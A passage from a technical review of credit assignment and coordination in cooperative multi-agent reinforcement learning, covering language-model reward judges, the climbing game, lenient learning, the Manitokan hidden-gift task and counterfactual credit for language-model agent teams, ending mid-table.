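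Lin and colleagues used three tasks. In the first, two agents had to press two switches to open a door. In the second, one agent cleared rubble so that another could reach victims. In the third, five pistons pushed a ball to the left. With rewards from GPT-4o, the agents reached the best possible return in about 250,000 steps on the switch task and about 210,000 on the rubble task. On the piston task, they learned more slowly with GPT-4o than with the other judges because GPT-4o had some trouble with the physics. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters was good enough for the rubble and piston tasks but failed on the switch task.

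These tests have important weaknesses. Each used only three runs. QMIX and VDN did poorly within the same short training period, but Lin and colleagues mention that both learned much faster after a few hundred thousand more steps. The prompt for the rubble task identified the pieces that blocked the only passages and specified which victims to rescue first, so some of the improvement may have come from the person who wrote the prompt. The reward resembles potential-based shaping, but the usual guarantee doesn't apply because the reward leaves out the discount factor and is 0 whenever an agent stands still, even if a teammate's move changed the score.

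Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MARS-RA*, released in July, show a multimodal model the camera images of two robots and ask which of them is contributing more to the team. Their program asks about every pair in both orders and converts the answers into a score cᵢ for each robot, using the Bradley–Terry model:

P(i beats j) = exp(cᵢ) / [exp(cᵢ) + exp(cⱼ)]

It then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. It uses each robot's share as the potential in a shaping reward, which it adds to the team reward. Comparing pairs can handle robots that run out of battery and come back later, as they do in these tasks. The team earns 1 for finishing and −1 for a collision or for running out of time. The figures below are for 50 million training steps, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. The judge's accuracy is how often it agreed with a detailed reward that the robots never received.

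| Task | Robots | Success with MAPPO and team reward only | Success with MARS-RA | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass through a gate | 2 | 2% | 52% | 63% |
| Herd sheep | 3 | 6% | 68% | 77% |
| Collect balls | 4 | 3% | 46% | 70% |

QMIX and COMA learned no useful cooperation on these tasks. A Shapley-based method did better with two robots than with three or four. Asking the same multimodal model to score each robot directly, without comparisons, gave less stable and generally worse results on these tasks, although it did about as well in the cooking game *Overcooked*. Wang and colleagues also used a smaller judge to train two robots for the gate task in a simulated copy of a real room. The real robots succeeded in 16 of 25 trials. In one successful trial, a robot waited at a distance until the other had cleared the gate.

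The improvement over the team reward alone is very large, but it may come more from frequent feedback than from dividing credit correctly. A team that succeeds 2 per cent of the time has little credit to divide. Wang and colleagues don't report a comparison in which all the robots get one shared hint from the same model, which would be useful here. A robot's share also changes for reasons unrelated to its work. If three robots are equally useful and one runs out of battery, the other two see their shares rise from 1/3 to 1/2, and each gets a shaping reward of about 0.16 at a discount factor of 0.99. They get a similar penalty when the third robot returns, so this adds noise more than a lasting incentive.

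More queries can reduce random errors but not consistent ones. Wang and colleagues prove that as the number of comparisons grows, the scores approach the judge's own consistent preferences, which may be wrong. Lin and colleagues found that four queries made up for many wrong answers, but they created these errors by flipping answers at random. A judge that always mistakes a waiting robot for an idle one would give the same wrong answer four times. Training with MARS-RA also took longer, up to 30 hours compared with 16 for MAPPO.

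### When the team reward is enough

Simple methods are often hard to beat. In *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021) compared independent learners with QMIX, COMA and MAPPO on two cooperative tasks. In one, each of two agents had to reach a landmark that only the other agent knew, so they had to communicate. An independent Q-learner with memory matched the specialised methods, while independent learners without memory did worse. In the other task, a two-player version of *Space Invaders*, MAPPO did best, and a simple independent Q-learner beat QMIX and COMA. The comparison with QMIX and COMA is not entirely fair, because their networks had memory, which seemed to be a disadvantage in this game.

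Lee and colleagues also trained the *Space Invaders* players on their individual rewards and, separately, on the sum of those rewards. Sharing the reward didn't harm the independent learners and had little effect on MAPPO. The players had the same goal and couldn't block each other, so they had little to coordinate.

With only two agents, there was also little noise to remove. By the earlier calculation, a rover that needs 58 tries of each plan in a team of thirty would need only two tries of each in a pair, so experiments with pairs of agents provide little evidence about large teams.

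Other results, including the StarCraft studies of independent PPO from the previous section, suggest that the team reward can also work with more agents. In Le and Ta's foraging task, MAPPO scored 0.77 with only the team reward, not far below the 0.85 it reached with learned links. Independent learners even beat COMA in Castellini and colleagues' predator task, so an inaccurate estimate of credit can evidently be worse than none.

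By contrast, exact difference rewards remained effective in the larger rover teams, where methods trained on the shared reward fell behind. Difference rewards also did better in the wildfire experiment. Explicit credit therefore seems most worthwhile for large teams that earn rewards often, particularly if the designer can calculate it exactly or if simulation takes a lot of computation. When the team almost never earns a reward, as in the robot tasks, better exploration or a hint is likely to help more than dividing G more accurately.

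A reasonable first step is to train MAPPO on the team reward alone, with a small team and then with the full one, keeping the task about equally hard. If the small team learns and the full team doesn't, noise from teammates is a likely cause, and a credit-assignment method is worth trying. If neither learns, the logged team rewards should show whether there was any credit to assign.

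## Learning to coordinate without sending messages

Accurate credit lets a rover learn how useful its last trip was, but not where its teammates will drive next. Rovers that can't send messages have to infer this from their sensor readings or rely on conventions they learned while training together.

Rovers that can see each other often don't need to send messages. Suppose two sites lie at 0 and 4 on a line, with rover 1 at position 1 and rover 2 at position 3. If each rover drives to the site that it is closer to than its teammate is, they observe both sites without exchanging messages. Differences in ability can also determine which rover goes to which site. In the running example, rover 1 can learn to leave site 2 to the rover that can reach no other site.

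If neither position nor ability determines which rover should go where, teammates can form a convention, a habit that works only because all of them follow it, such as driving on the left. If rover 1 happens to go north in most early episodes, rover 2 earns more by going south, which makes north the better choice for rover 1. A central critic can speed this up by learning which pairs of trips go well together. However, a convention covers only what stays the same between training and the mission, so rover 2's policy can reflect that rover 1 usually goes north, but not that rover 1 has a broken wheel today.

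### Breaking a tie between identical rovers

Suppose two rovers start at the same point, with one site to the left and another equally far to the right. One rover is enough to observe a site, and each observed site adds 0.5 to the team reward G. If both rovers run the same network and always take its highest-scoring action, they get the same readings and drive to the same site, so G is 0.5 in every episode. Changing the reward can't help, because no network weights would send the two rovers in different directions.

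Randomness can separate the rovers. If each tosses a coin once, they split up half the time and G averages 0.75. They do better if they can sense each other and toss again at every step until they separate, because their readings differ after that. Only one pair in 32 would still be together after five tosses. Noise in the rovers' movements or sensors can have the same effect. Without randomness or noise, two rovers could keep making the same moves even if they sensed each other perfectly.

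Adding each rover's number to its observations is more reliable. A single network can then learn to send rover 1 left and rover 2 right, which gives a G of 1 every time. However, the rovers may follow their numbers even when they have better information, such as when rover 1 starts closer to the right-hand site. Training from varied starting positions, and sometimes with a rover missing, encourages them to use the numbers only to break ties.

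Separate networks break the tie during training because they start with different random weights and have different experiences. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) tested this with two agents that each chose between two actions and earned 10 if their choices matched and 0 otherwise. Renaming one agent's actions turns this game into the problem of choosing different sites. Independent learners quickly settled on one of the two matching pairs, and each pair emerged in about half of the trials. Agents that could also observe their partner's choices learned only slightly faster.

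A drawback of separate networks is that each one learns only from its own agent's experience. Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020), in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, keep the networks separate but train each of them on every agent's steps. They multiply the update from a teammate's step by

πᵢ(a|o) / πₖ(a|o)

where πₖ(a|o) is the probability with which teammate k chose action a after observation o, and πᵢ(a|o) is the probability that agent i would have chosen it. If these are 0.5 and 0.6, the step gets a weight of 1.2. If agent i would have chosen the action with a probability of only 0.01, the weight is 0.02 and the step hardly counts. Agents with different roles therefore learn less from each other.

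One test used a simulated warehouse where robots fetched requested shelves. In the hardest version, four robots with shared experience averaged 24.0 deliveries per episode over five runs, compared with 13.8 for robots that learned separately and 9.5 for robots that shared one policy. Christianos and colleagues attribute the shared policy's lower result to the limits that identical policies place on coordination. They attribute the separate learners' lower result partly to differences in learning speed. A robot that learns early makes most of the deliveries, which leaves the others little reward to learn from. Shared experience lets all the robots improve at a similar rate. The method assumes that all agents have the same kinds of observations and actions and can learn something useful from each other's steps, so it wouldn't work directly for a rover and a drone.

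### The climbing game

A convention can be stable and still be a poor one. Claus and Boutilier's climbing game is the standard example. Two agents each choose one of three actions, and both receive the payoff shown. The last column shows agent A's average payoff if agent B chooses at random.

| | B: first | B: second | B: third | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: first | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
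| A: second | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.7 |
| A: third | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |

The best result, 11, requires both agents to choose their first action, but early in training each agent's partner is still exploring. In *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012) use the averages in the last column to show why A then prefers its third action. B's averages are −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7, so it also prefers its third action, and the agents start out earning 5.

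They can improve on this by switching actions one at a time. While B chooses its third action, A earns 6 instead of 5 by switching to its second. B then earns 7 instead of 6 by switching to its second as well. In Claus and Boutilier's experiment, the agents made this climb and then stayed at 7. An agent that switches to its first action while the other stays on its second gets −30. If its partner mixes the first and second actions, the agent earns more on average from its first action than its second only when the partner chooses the first more than 47 per cent of the time.

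Better credit assignment doesn't solve this problem, because the difference reward D doesn't change the order of A's three averages. The problem arises because an ordinary learner judges an action by its average result over whatever its partner happens to do. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, call this relative overgeneralization. It can be a serious problem for rovers when a valuable site needs several of them, a wasted trip carries a large penalty, and each rover can earn a small reward alone at a safer site.

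Reducing exploration over time lets the partner become predictable, but success depends on how quickly exploration falls. Matignon and colleagues show this in a related game where either of two joint actions earns a reward of 10, a safe choice earns 2, and the reward is −100 if each agent chooses its part of a different joint action. They controlled exploration with a "temperature" that was multiplied by a fixed factor after every round. With a factor of 0.9, ordinary Q-learning never found a best joint action. It succeeded in 97 per cent of trials with a factor of 0.997 and in 73 per cent with 0.998.

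Exploration also becomes harder to ignore in larger teams. If each of n agents explores independently with probability ε, the chance that at least one is exploring is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 5 per cent, that is about 10 per cent for two rovers and 79 per cent for thirty.

### Making allowances for a partner's mistakes

An optimistic learner values each action by the best result it has produced, assuming that worse results were its partner's fault. In the climbing game, A would value its three actions at 11, 7 and 5 and choose the first. This method, called distributed Q-learning, provably finds the best policies for the team if the environment has no randomness. If there is randomness, a lucky result can make the learner overvalue an action. Suppose the joint action that gives 7 instead gave 14 or 0 with equal probability, which still averages 7. A would then value its second action at 14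 and choose it over the first, even though the joint action that always gives 11 is better on average.

Hysteretic learning is a compromise. The agent raises its estimate quickly after a good result and lowers it slowly after a bad one:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r − Q(a)] if r ≥ Q(a)

Q(a) ← Q(a) + β[r − Q(a)] otherwise

where r is the reward and β is smaller than α. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, A's estimates against a random partner settle near 6.7, 4.8 and 4.2, so the first action already looks best. In this game, β has to be less than a fifth of α for that to happen. Luck can still mislead the agent, though less often. If both agents settle on the second joint action and it pays 14 or 0, its estimated value rises to about 12.7, and they have no reason to leave.

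Lenient learning begins with optimism and gradually gives it up. In Wei and Luke's version, the agent always learns from a reward at least as high as its estimate, but it learns from a lower one only with probability

1 − exp[−1/(θT)]

where T is a temperature kept separately for each action, and θ controls how long the leniency lasts. T starts at 50 and falls by half a per cent each time the agent uses the action. With θ = 1, the agent accepts 2 per cent of disappointing results at the start and 39 per cent after about 640 uses, when T has fallen to 2. In tasks with many situations, the agent keeps a temperature for each combination of situation and action. As *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, it can then be lenient about combinations it has rarely tried and realistic about familiar ones.

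Wei and Luke compared these methods on the climbing game in 10,000 runs each. The table gives the share of runs that ended on the best joint action.

| Learner | Fixed payoffs | Partly random payoffs | Fully random payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 17% | 18% | 18% |
| Optimistic | 100% | 28% | 39% |
| Hysteretic | 100% | 75% | 26% |
| Lenient | 100% | 99% | 90% |

Lenient learning did very well, but it is Wei and Luke's own method, and they tuned every method separately for each game. They set θ to ten million for fixed payoffs, 1,000 for partly random ones and 10 for fully random ones, so a designer would need to know how noisy the task is or search for a good value. The other methods also depend on their settings. In tests by Matignon and colleagues, the optimistic learner succeeded in 7 per cent of runs with partly random payoffs, and the hysteretic learner succeeded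 in none with fully random ones.

Ignoring bad results is dangerous if some of them are warnings. Matignon and colleagues trained two predators to catch a prey on a grid, with a penalty of 50 for colliding or for attacking without support. After training, the optimistic pair made about 25 captures per trial and received 6,109 penalties over the last 1,000 trials. The hysteretic pair made about 40 captures and received 3,333 penalties. Ordinary Q-learning had the fewest penalties, 2,325, but also the fewest captures. This is a reason to keep damage to rovers out of any reward that the learner treats optimistically, and to limit that damage separately.

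Ordinary Q-learning is sometimes good enough. In another test by Matignon and colleagues, 270 small actuators learned to push an object across a surface, with about 16 of them affecting it at any moment. Ordinary Q-learning cut the time to reach the goal to about 20 steps, although the best possible was about three. The optimistic learners failed, and the hysteretic learners did no better than the ordinary ones.

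*Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) is a more recent paper that still uses optimism. It introduces MaxMax Q-learning, in which an agent samples several possible next states and learns from the one with the highest estimated value. The agent does this to estimate what would happen if its teammates acted well. Designers should also test such a method in a noisy version of the task, because a good next state may be due to chance rather than a teammate's actions.

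### Remembering good partners

Evolutionary search has the same difficulty when each rover has its own population of policies, and it tends to favour policies that do tolerably well with anybody. Colby and Tumer (2012), in *Shaping Fitness Functions for Coevolving Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, therefore also test each policy with the best team found so far. Its score is

F = αD + (1 − α)[G(best team with the new policy) − G(best team)]

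where D is the policy's difference reward in its current team. In the second term, the new policy takes the place of the corresponding member of the remembered team. Colby and Tumer give the two terms equal weight.

In the climbing game, if the remembered team is the one that earns 11 and the payoff is used in place of D, A's average scores against random partners are −3.2 for the first action, −23.3 for the second and −4.7 for the third. The first action now scores highest, even though the partners still choose at random. But if the best team so far had earned 7 with the second joint action, the first action would score −21.7. Remembering a mediocre team can therefore keep the search from finding a better one. A better team can still replace it, but only if the search finds all its members in the same trial. One random pair in nine is the best team in the climbing game, while in a large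 rover team such a find may almost never happen.

Colby and Tumer tested the method in a rover simulation with between 10 and 100 rovers and as many sites as rovers. It beat evolution on D alone, evolution on G, and a lenient method that tried each policy in up to ten teams and kept its highest D. Its advantage over G grew with team size and averaged 48.7 per cent across their experiments. Much of that improvement comes from D. They credit D alone with gains of up to 50 per cent, and D combined with the remembered team with gains of up to 75 per cent. Their learning curves plot performance against generations, which leaves out the extra simulated episodes that the lenient and remembered-team methods need in each generation. One rover was enough to observe a site, so the experiments didn't test whether remembered partners help when coupling is high.

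### Rewards that produce roles

Designers can also encourage teammates to specialise by giving them different rewards. *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2014) describes two agents that learn individual rewards while they work. In the main task, food appears at the end of one of five corridors, and a shelter breaks down with probability 0.3 at each step. The team does best if one agent fetches food and the other stays to repair the shelter, but the agents can't discuss who does what.

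Each agent plans with the team reward plus a weighted bonus for visiting places it hasn't visited recently. A learning program adjusts each agent's weight to increase the team reward. In most of 100 runs, one agent's weight became slightly positive, which made it better at finding food, and the other's became slightly negative, which kept it near the shelter. Agents with individually learned rewards did slightly better than agents that shared one learned reward, and both groups did far better than agents that planned with the team reward alone.

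Giving each agent a different reward doesn't always help. In a second task, where two agents had to corner a prey and didn't need separate roles, the shared learned reward did better. Even in the food task, agents that planned with the team reward specialised just as well when they could look far enough ahead, so the individual rewards were making up for limited planning. Liu and colleagues also gave the agents a perfect model of the environment, and similar rewards may be harder to learn for rovers that don't have one.

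A designer who assigns roles by hand should check each reward against G and then test the team with one agent removed at a time. If the forager fails and the repairer's reward still penalises exploration, the repairer will keep maintaining the shelter and the team will have no food.

### Testing agents with unfamiliar partners

All of these methods can produce a team that works well only with its original members. In the matching game, half the trials ended with both agents choosing the first action and half with both choosing the second. Each team earned 10, but two agents taken from different kinds of team would earn 0 together, even though neither had learned anything wrong.

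A designer can find out whether this has happened by training several teams with different random seeds and exchanging their members. Ten teams of two give ten original pairs and 90 mixed pairs that keep one agent in each role. If five teams had adopted each convention in the matching game, every original pair would score 10, so testing only those pairs would not reveal the conflicting conventions. Only 40 of the mixed pairs would match, and their average score would be 4.4.

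Mixed teams of rovers may fail less completely. Suppose each of ten separately trained teams has learned to send one rover to each of ten sites, with rovers assigned to sites at random. If every rover went to its usual site, a team with one rover from each of the original teams would cover about 6.5 sites on average, and fewer than one in 2,000 such teams would cover all ten. Rovers that can see an occupied site and go elsewhere should do better, so the test also measures how much the rovers rely on what they sense.

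Some learning rules depend on the partner using the same rule. Distributed Q-learning, for example, breaks ties by keeping an action until another one looks better. Wei and Luke point out that this works only if the partner does the same. They also cite experiments by Sullivan and colleagues (2006), in which lenient learners easily found the best joint action when paired with each other but had difficulty with partners that used entirely different algorithms. Agents with fixed policies have even less opportunity to adjust than the agents in those experiments, which were still learning together.

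A rover may score low with unfamiliar teammates because their conventions differ, or because it meets situations that never came up with its old teammates, such as a partner that drives more slowly. Looking at the scores of individual pairs helps to distinguish these causes. If the teams fall into groups whose members work well together but fail with outsiders, different conventions are the likely cause. If one team's rovers do badly with every other team's, their policies probably depend too much on details of their own training.

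Private conventions are acceptable if the operator always deploys and replaces the whole team together, so the test matters most when rovers will be replaced individually. In that case, it is safer to fix the convention in advance, for example by sending the closest rover to each site and using serial numbers to break ties. Training with partners from many runs should also help, but the designer should keep some partners out of training for the final test.

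### When messages are worth adding

A convention is enough if the rovers only need to agree in advance on who does what. A message becomes useful when one rover has information that should change what another does, and the other can't sense or infer it in time. In the task Lee and colleagues used, for example, each agent had to reach a landmark known only to its partner.

Designers can estimate the benefit of a message before building a radio. Suppose a site needs two rovers, and in each mission one of two possible sites is blocked, each equally likely. Only rover 1 can sense which one is open. Without a message, rover 2 guesses correctly half the time. If messages get through 80 per cent of the time and rover 2 guesses otherwise, they meet at the open site in 90 per cent of missions. If the site is worth 1, the message adds 0.4 on average, so it is worth sending if the energy and time it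 uses are worth less than that. If rover 2 can see rover 1 set off and has time to follow it, the message saves only the time rover 2 would spend waiting to see where rover 1 goes.

A simulator can provide a similar estimate for more complicated tasks. The designer trains one team as usual and another whose policies receive all the teammates' current observations, which is equivalent to unlimited, perfect communication. If the second team does much better, the comparison is worth repeating with realistic delays and lost messages. If it does no better, messages are less likely to help, though the extra inputs may have made learning harder.

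It is less obvious that agents need messages in the climbing game. Two agents stuck at a payoff of 7 could use messages to agree to switch to the first joint action together, and neither would have a reason to lie, since they receive the same payoff. But a training program that tries changing both agents' actions at once could find the same solution in the simulator, and the agents could then use it without communicating during the mission.

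Rovers that learn to send messages also need to agree on what the messages mean. A signal of 1 may come to mean the left-hand site in one training run and the right-hand site in another. If rovers from different runs must work together, the designer should fix the meanings of the signals before training and test the rovers in mixed teams.

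## Learning to give something up for a teammate

Some tasks require an agent to leave something behind for a teammate that may never find out who left it. Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, call this a hidden gift. Their example is a neighbour who leaves the parking space outside your house free while you are out. They used the Manitokan task to test whether agents can learn to give such gifts. The task is named after a practice of Indigenous nations on the North American plains, who left goods at effigies for others to use.

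### One key and two doors

Two agents move around a 4-by-4 grid. Each has its own locked door, but there is only one key. An agent that opens its door earns 0.5. Once both doors are open, each agent earns another 1.0 and the episode ends. Otherwise it ends after 150 steps. The agents can move forward, turn left or right, pick up the key, drop it, or open a door, and each sees only the nine squares around it.

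The agent that reaches the key first has to open its own door, drop the key and then leave it alone.

| After the first agent opens its door | First agent's total | Second agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| it keeps the key | 0.5 | 0 |
| it drops the key, but the second agent never opens its door | 0.5 | 0 |
| it drops the key, and the second agent opens its door | 1.5 | 1.5 |

At this point, dropping the key can't reduce the first agent's reward, but it brings no immediate reward. The first agent benefits only if the second agent finds the key, carries it to its door and opens it. Suppose the second agent manages this in 5 per cent of attempts early in training and takes 30 steps. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, dropping the key is then worth about 0.04 to the first agent. If the second agent's success rate rises to 90 per cent, the same action is worth about 0.67.

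An agent that drops the key before opening its own door may lose the 0.5, and untrained agents drop the key at random moments. An agent that has learned to pick up keys may also pick this one up again right after dropping it.

The second agent can't tell from the key whether anybody has used it, so opening its door earns it 0.5 on some occasions and 1.5 on others, for no visible reason. It will sometimes have clues about the gift, though, because the grid is small, agents can see each other and the doors at close range, and a door disappears once it is open. The 2025 abstract described people who benefit from such acts as "unaware" of them. In the version published in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* in 2026, Malenfant and Richards changed this to "uncertain", which fits the task better.

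### Worse than acting at random

Malenfant and Richards tested nine learning methods. Five of them, COMA, VDN, QMIX, MAPPO and independent PPO, appeared in earlier sections. The sixth was a plain policy-gradient method in which each agent has its own critic. The others were QTRAN, which also splits the team's value among the agents, MAVEN, which adds more thorough exploration, and SAF, which lets agents share information through a learned channel. All the agents had a memory of earlier observations. Each method had ten training runs with different random seeds, and each run used 32 parallel copies of the task, with 10,000 episodes per copy.

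With every method, the agents ended up opening both doors less often than agents that acted at random.

| Method | Opening its own door | Dropping the key |
|---|---|---|
| VDN, QMIX, QTRAN, MAVEN | failed | fell to zero |
| COMA | failed | rare, and never led to both doors opening |
| MAPPO, SAF | learned | fell almost to zero |
| Independent PPO | learned | continued, but one agent dropped it more as the other dropped it less |
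| Plain policy gradient | some learning | rare, but sometimes led to both doors opening |

Random agents did better because they sometimes dropped the key at a useful moment. Training removed these lucky drops before the agents could learn from them. Agents trained with the value-splitting methods dropped the key in some episodes at first, but later they either held on to it or avoided it. Malenfant and Richards suspect that methods with shared value estimates did worst because the unrewarded agent adds noise to what both agents learn. More exploration slightly raised joint success for MAPPO, independent PPO, VDN and QMIX, but VDN and QMIX only did about as well as random agents.

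Malenfant and Richards then gave more information to agents trained with COMA, MAPPO, QMIX and the plain policy gradient. First, they told each agent whether its own door was open and whether it was holding the key. An agent could now learn to drop the key only after opening its door, but none of the four methods did better than random.

Next, Malenfant and Richards told each agent its own last action. Policy-gradient agents now opened both doors much more often than random agents, while the other three methods still failed. The researchers reason that an agent has trouble crediting a drop if it doesn't know that it dropped anything.

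Missing information can't be the whole explanation. These agents had memory, so an agent that was told it held the key at one step and didn't hold it at the next could work out that it had dropped it. Perhaps the last action is easier for a network to use. A later test is also hard to explain by missing information alone. Agents that saw their last two or four actions did worse than those that saw only one, while agents that saw eight or sixteen did about as well as those that saw one. Shuffling the order of the eight actions reduced success almost to zero.

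The input that helped shows the giver its own past action but shows the recipient nothing new about the gift. In all of the experiments, the recipient is never told that its partner has already used the key, so the results don't measure how much harder hiding the gift makes the task. Visibly marking used keys would test this directly.

### Rewarding the gift itself

Malenfant and Richards also changed the rewards of the policy-gradient agents that could see their last action. One version added a reward the first time an agent dropped the key after opening its door. The agents learned to open both doors faster than with the normal reward. The added reward works because it comes right when the agent takes the missing step, but the designer has to know that step in advance.

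A penalty for holding the key was much less successful. Agents lost 0.5 for every step they held it after opening their door (a figure caption gives the penalty as 1), and they learned to avoid the key altogether. This is probably because an agent that held the key for just two steps after opening its door lost 1.0, twice the reward for opening it. Until an agent learns to drop the key promptly, it does better by never picking it up.

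Removing either of the original rewards also hurt performance. Agents rewarded only for opening their own doors never achieved joint success, as expected, but agents rewarded only for opening both doors did badly too. The small reward for opening its own door teaches an agent the skill it needs to use what a partner gives it.

### Correcting for a partner that is still learning

Even the successful policy-gradient agents had very uneven results during training. Malenfant and Richards attribute this to the partner's changing policy, because the value of dropping the key depends on what the partner will do with it. Their remedy draws on LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), a 2017 method in which an agent accounts for how its own behaviour affects the other agent's next update.

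They separate the expected reward for opening both doors from the reward for an agent's own door. The agent keeps its ordinary policy-gradient update and adds a term for how the expected joint reward changes as the agents' policies change. The published formula for agent j with partner i is

update for j = E[∇ⱼ log πⱼ(aⱼ|oⱼ) Q(oⱼ, aⱼ) + Ψ ∇ⱼ∇ᵢ J_c]

J_c = E[γᵀ r_c]

Ψ = 1 / E[log π_c(a|o)]

The first part of the update is the ordinary policy gradient, with the agent's observation o in place of the full state. J_c is the expected joint reward, r_c is the reward of 1.0 for opening both doors, and T is the step at which the second door opens. ∇ⱼ and ∇ᵢ are derivatives with respect to the two agents' network weights, and π_c is the policy at step T. A second version, called self-correction, uses only the agent's own policy and weights. Both versions work only if the joint part of the reward is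 known.

The derivation has serious problems. The ordinary gradient is a list with one number per weight, while ∇ⱼ∇ᵢ J_c is a table with one number for every pair of weights, so they can't be added as written. LOLA multiplies a similar table by another gradient to get a list. Malenfant and Richards say that their term can be computed with finite differences, but their formula doesn't specify what to multiply the table by. They also call E[log π_c] the policy's entropy, which measures how unpredictable its actions are, but it is minus the entropy. Ψ is therefore negative, and its magnitude grows without limit as the policy becomes predictable. An entropy of 0.5 gives a Ψ of −2, and an entropy of 0.01 gives −100.

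The published version fixes one error in the 2025 version, which defined Ψ as 1 / E[∇ log π_c]. The average of that gradient over a policy's own actions is always zero, so the formula divided by zero. Anyone reimplementing the method would need the code as well as the equations.

The term may still work as a practical technique, whatever its justification. Malenfant and Richards trained policy-gradient agents for 26,000 episodes per copy, all with their last action as an input:

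| Added to the policy gradient | Variance of joint success |
|---|---|
| nothing | high, with sharp spikes |
| a bonus for varied actions | about the same, except very early |
| correction using both agents | somewhat lower and steadier |
| self-correction | lowest |

All four reached a fairly high rate of joint success, so the correction mainly made learning more reliable. Agents with the correction took longer to learn to earn their first reward quickly. Malenfant and Richards suggest that self-correction did better because using both policies adds noise. Two versions of LOLA reached a similar median success rate by the end of training but were less stable than self-correction. Over all of training, their median success was lower than the plain policy gradient's.

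Malenfant and Richards found some evidence that the self-correction term affects what the agents learn to do. When they reversed its sign, the agents competed for the key and stopped dropping it. They also report a correlation of 0.996 between the term's size and joint success, but this is weaker evidence because the term is calculated from the joint reward and would rise with success anyway.

### How far the result reaches

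The failures of VDN, QMIX and QTRAN may have little to do with gifts. In a test with one agent, one key and one door, plain policy gradients and PPO learned to open the door, but a deep Q-network, the single-agent relative of VDN, QMIX and QTRAN, stayed below 50 per cent success even after an extensive search for better settings. The three methods may therefore have trouble opening even one door, so their failure to open two doesn't show that credit assignment between agents is the problem.

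The PPO results are more informative, since PPO could solve the single-agent task. Malenfant and Richards haven't established why it failed with two agents. They suspect PPO's limit on how far each update can change the policy, which may cause trouble when the partner keeps changing. But MAPPO and independent PPO also used a different network design from the plain policy gradient and a learning rate one-fifth as high. MAPPO is still a sensible first choice for many team tasks, but this result is a good reason to run a plain policy gradient alongside it.

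COMA is a closer comparison because it used the same policy network, optimiser and learning rate as the policy-gradient agents. However, it had a different critic and stored 320 past episodes instead of 32, so it may have learned from more outdated behaviour. Malenfant and Richards blame the counterfactual baseline, which made COMA's loss excessively negative.

It is also unclear how independent the successful agents were. The 2025 version calls them independent, and the published one calls them decentralised. But the table of settings lists their critics as "disjoint" and their policy network as "joint", which seems to mean that the two agents shared a policy network. If so, an agent that learned to open its door would also have made its partner more competent, and gifts would have started to lead to reward sooner. The agents trained with independent PPO had separate policy networks.

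The successful agents also relied on a fixed turn order, with the same agent always moving first within each step. Alternating the order between episodes greatly reduced joint success, and randomizing the order almost eliminated it. Malenfant and Richards suggest that the agents could no longer predict which of them would reach the key first. Relying on turn order looks like one of the conventions from the previous section, so it would be worth testing the agents with partners from other training runs.

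The task should be harder for larger teams, because the key has to change hands more often and the reward comes later. If each handover succeeded 60 per cent of the time, two agents would open both doors in 60 per cent of episodes, but five agents would need four handovers and open all their doors in only 13 per cent. Malenfant and Richards report results only for two agents, so their results don't show whether seeing the last action would be enough for five.

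Independent replications would be valuable, particularly with better-tuned versions of the methods that failed. *Emergent Reciprocity Through Temporal Credit Assignment* (Nguyen, Malenfant and Richards, 2025) also studies reciprocity inspired by Manitokan, but two of its three authors co-wrote the original study.

### Costly help and unrewarded help

Rover 1 and the first agent with the key both have to help a teammate, but only rover 1 gives up some of its own reward to do so. Its local reward favours the nearer site, so better memory or exploration wouldn't lead it to make the longer trip the team needs.

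The agent with the key, by contrast, has already earned its 0.5 and gains nothing more by keeping the key. Its own reward is highest if it drops the key and its partner succeeds, so a perfect learner with a competent partner would drop it. This is hard to learn because the benefit comes later and depends on the partner.

A small change to the key task would make helping a teammate lower an agent's own expected reward. Suppose an agent received 0.01 for each step it held the key and opened its door with 100 steps left. Without discounting, keeping the key would then earn it 1.0, the same as the joint reward. Since a partner sometimes fails, the agent would do better on average by keeping the key, even though a successful handover adds 2.5 to the two agents' combined reward. Showing the agent its last action might then help it learn to keep the key.

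A designer can distinguish the two cases by scripting the helpful action in a simulator, with a partner already trained for its job, and comparing the helper's own reward with and without the action. If helping lowers the helper's reward, the designer has to change the reward. If helping raises it but the agents still don't learn to help, the incentive is already there, and the designer can include the agents' recent actions in their inputs, train the partner's skill first, or add a temporary reward for the helpful step.

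## Credit and sacrifice in teams of language-model agents

While a rover acts by moving, a language-model agent acts by writing text. A team of such agents may pass a plan, a draft and a review from one agent to the next before a program scores the final answer. Developers often train these teams by giving every agent that score. If the answer is right, training makes everything the agents wrote more probable, including messages that added nothing. Hasan, Verma and colleagues (2026) point out in *GeoDisaster* that even an agent that broke its instructions gets a positive update if the others made up for it.

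Many of these teams learn with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The team tries the same question several times, and each attempt's score counts only relative to the average across those attempts. This prevents every attempt at an easy question from being rewarded, but all the agents in one attempt still receive the same relative score.

### Leaving out one agent's message

Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization (CCPO), released in March 2026, applies the difference reward to a pair of language models. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, call them the Thinker and the Solver. Training on a maths problem goes as follows:

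1. The Thinker reads the problem and writes out some reasoning.
2. The Solver reads the problem and the reasoning, and writes an answer. A program marks it 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The Solver answers the same problem without the Thinker's reasoning, and the program marks that answer too.
4. The Thinker's credit is the first mark minus the second.
5. The Solver receives a combination of the two marks, because removing the Solver would leave no answer to mark.
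6. The training program rescales these credits and passes them to GRPO or a similar algorithm.

| Answer with the Thinker | Answer without the Thinker | Shared reward | Thinker's credit |
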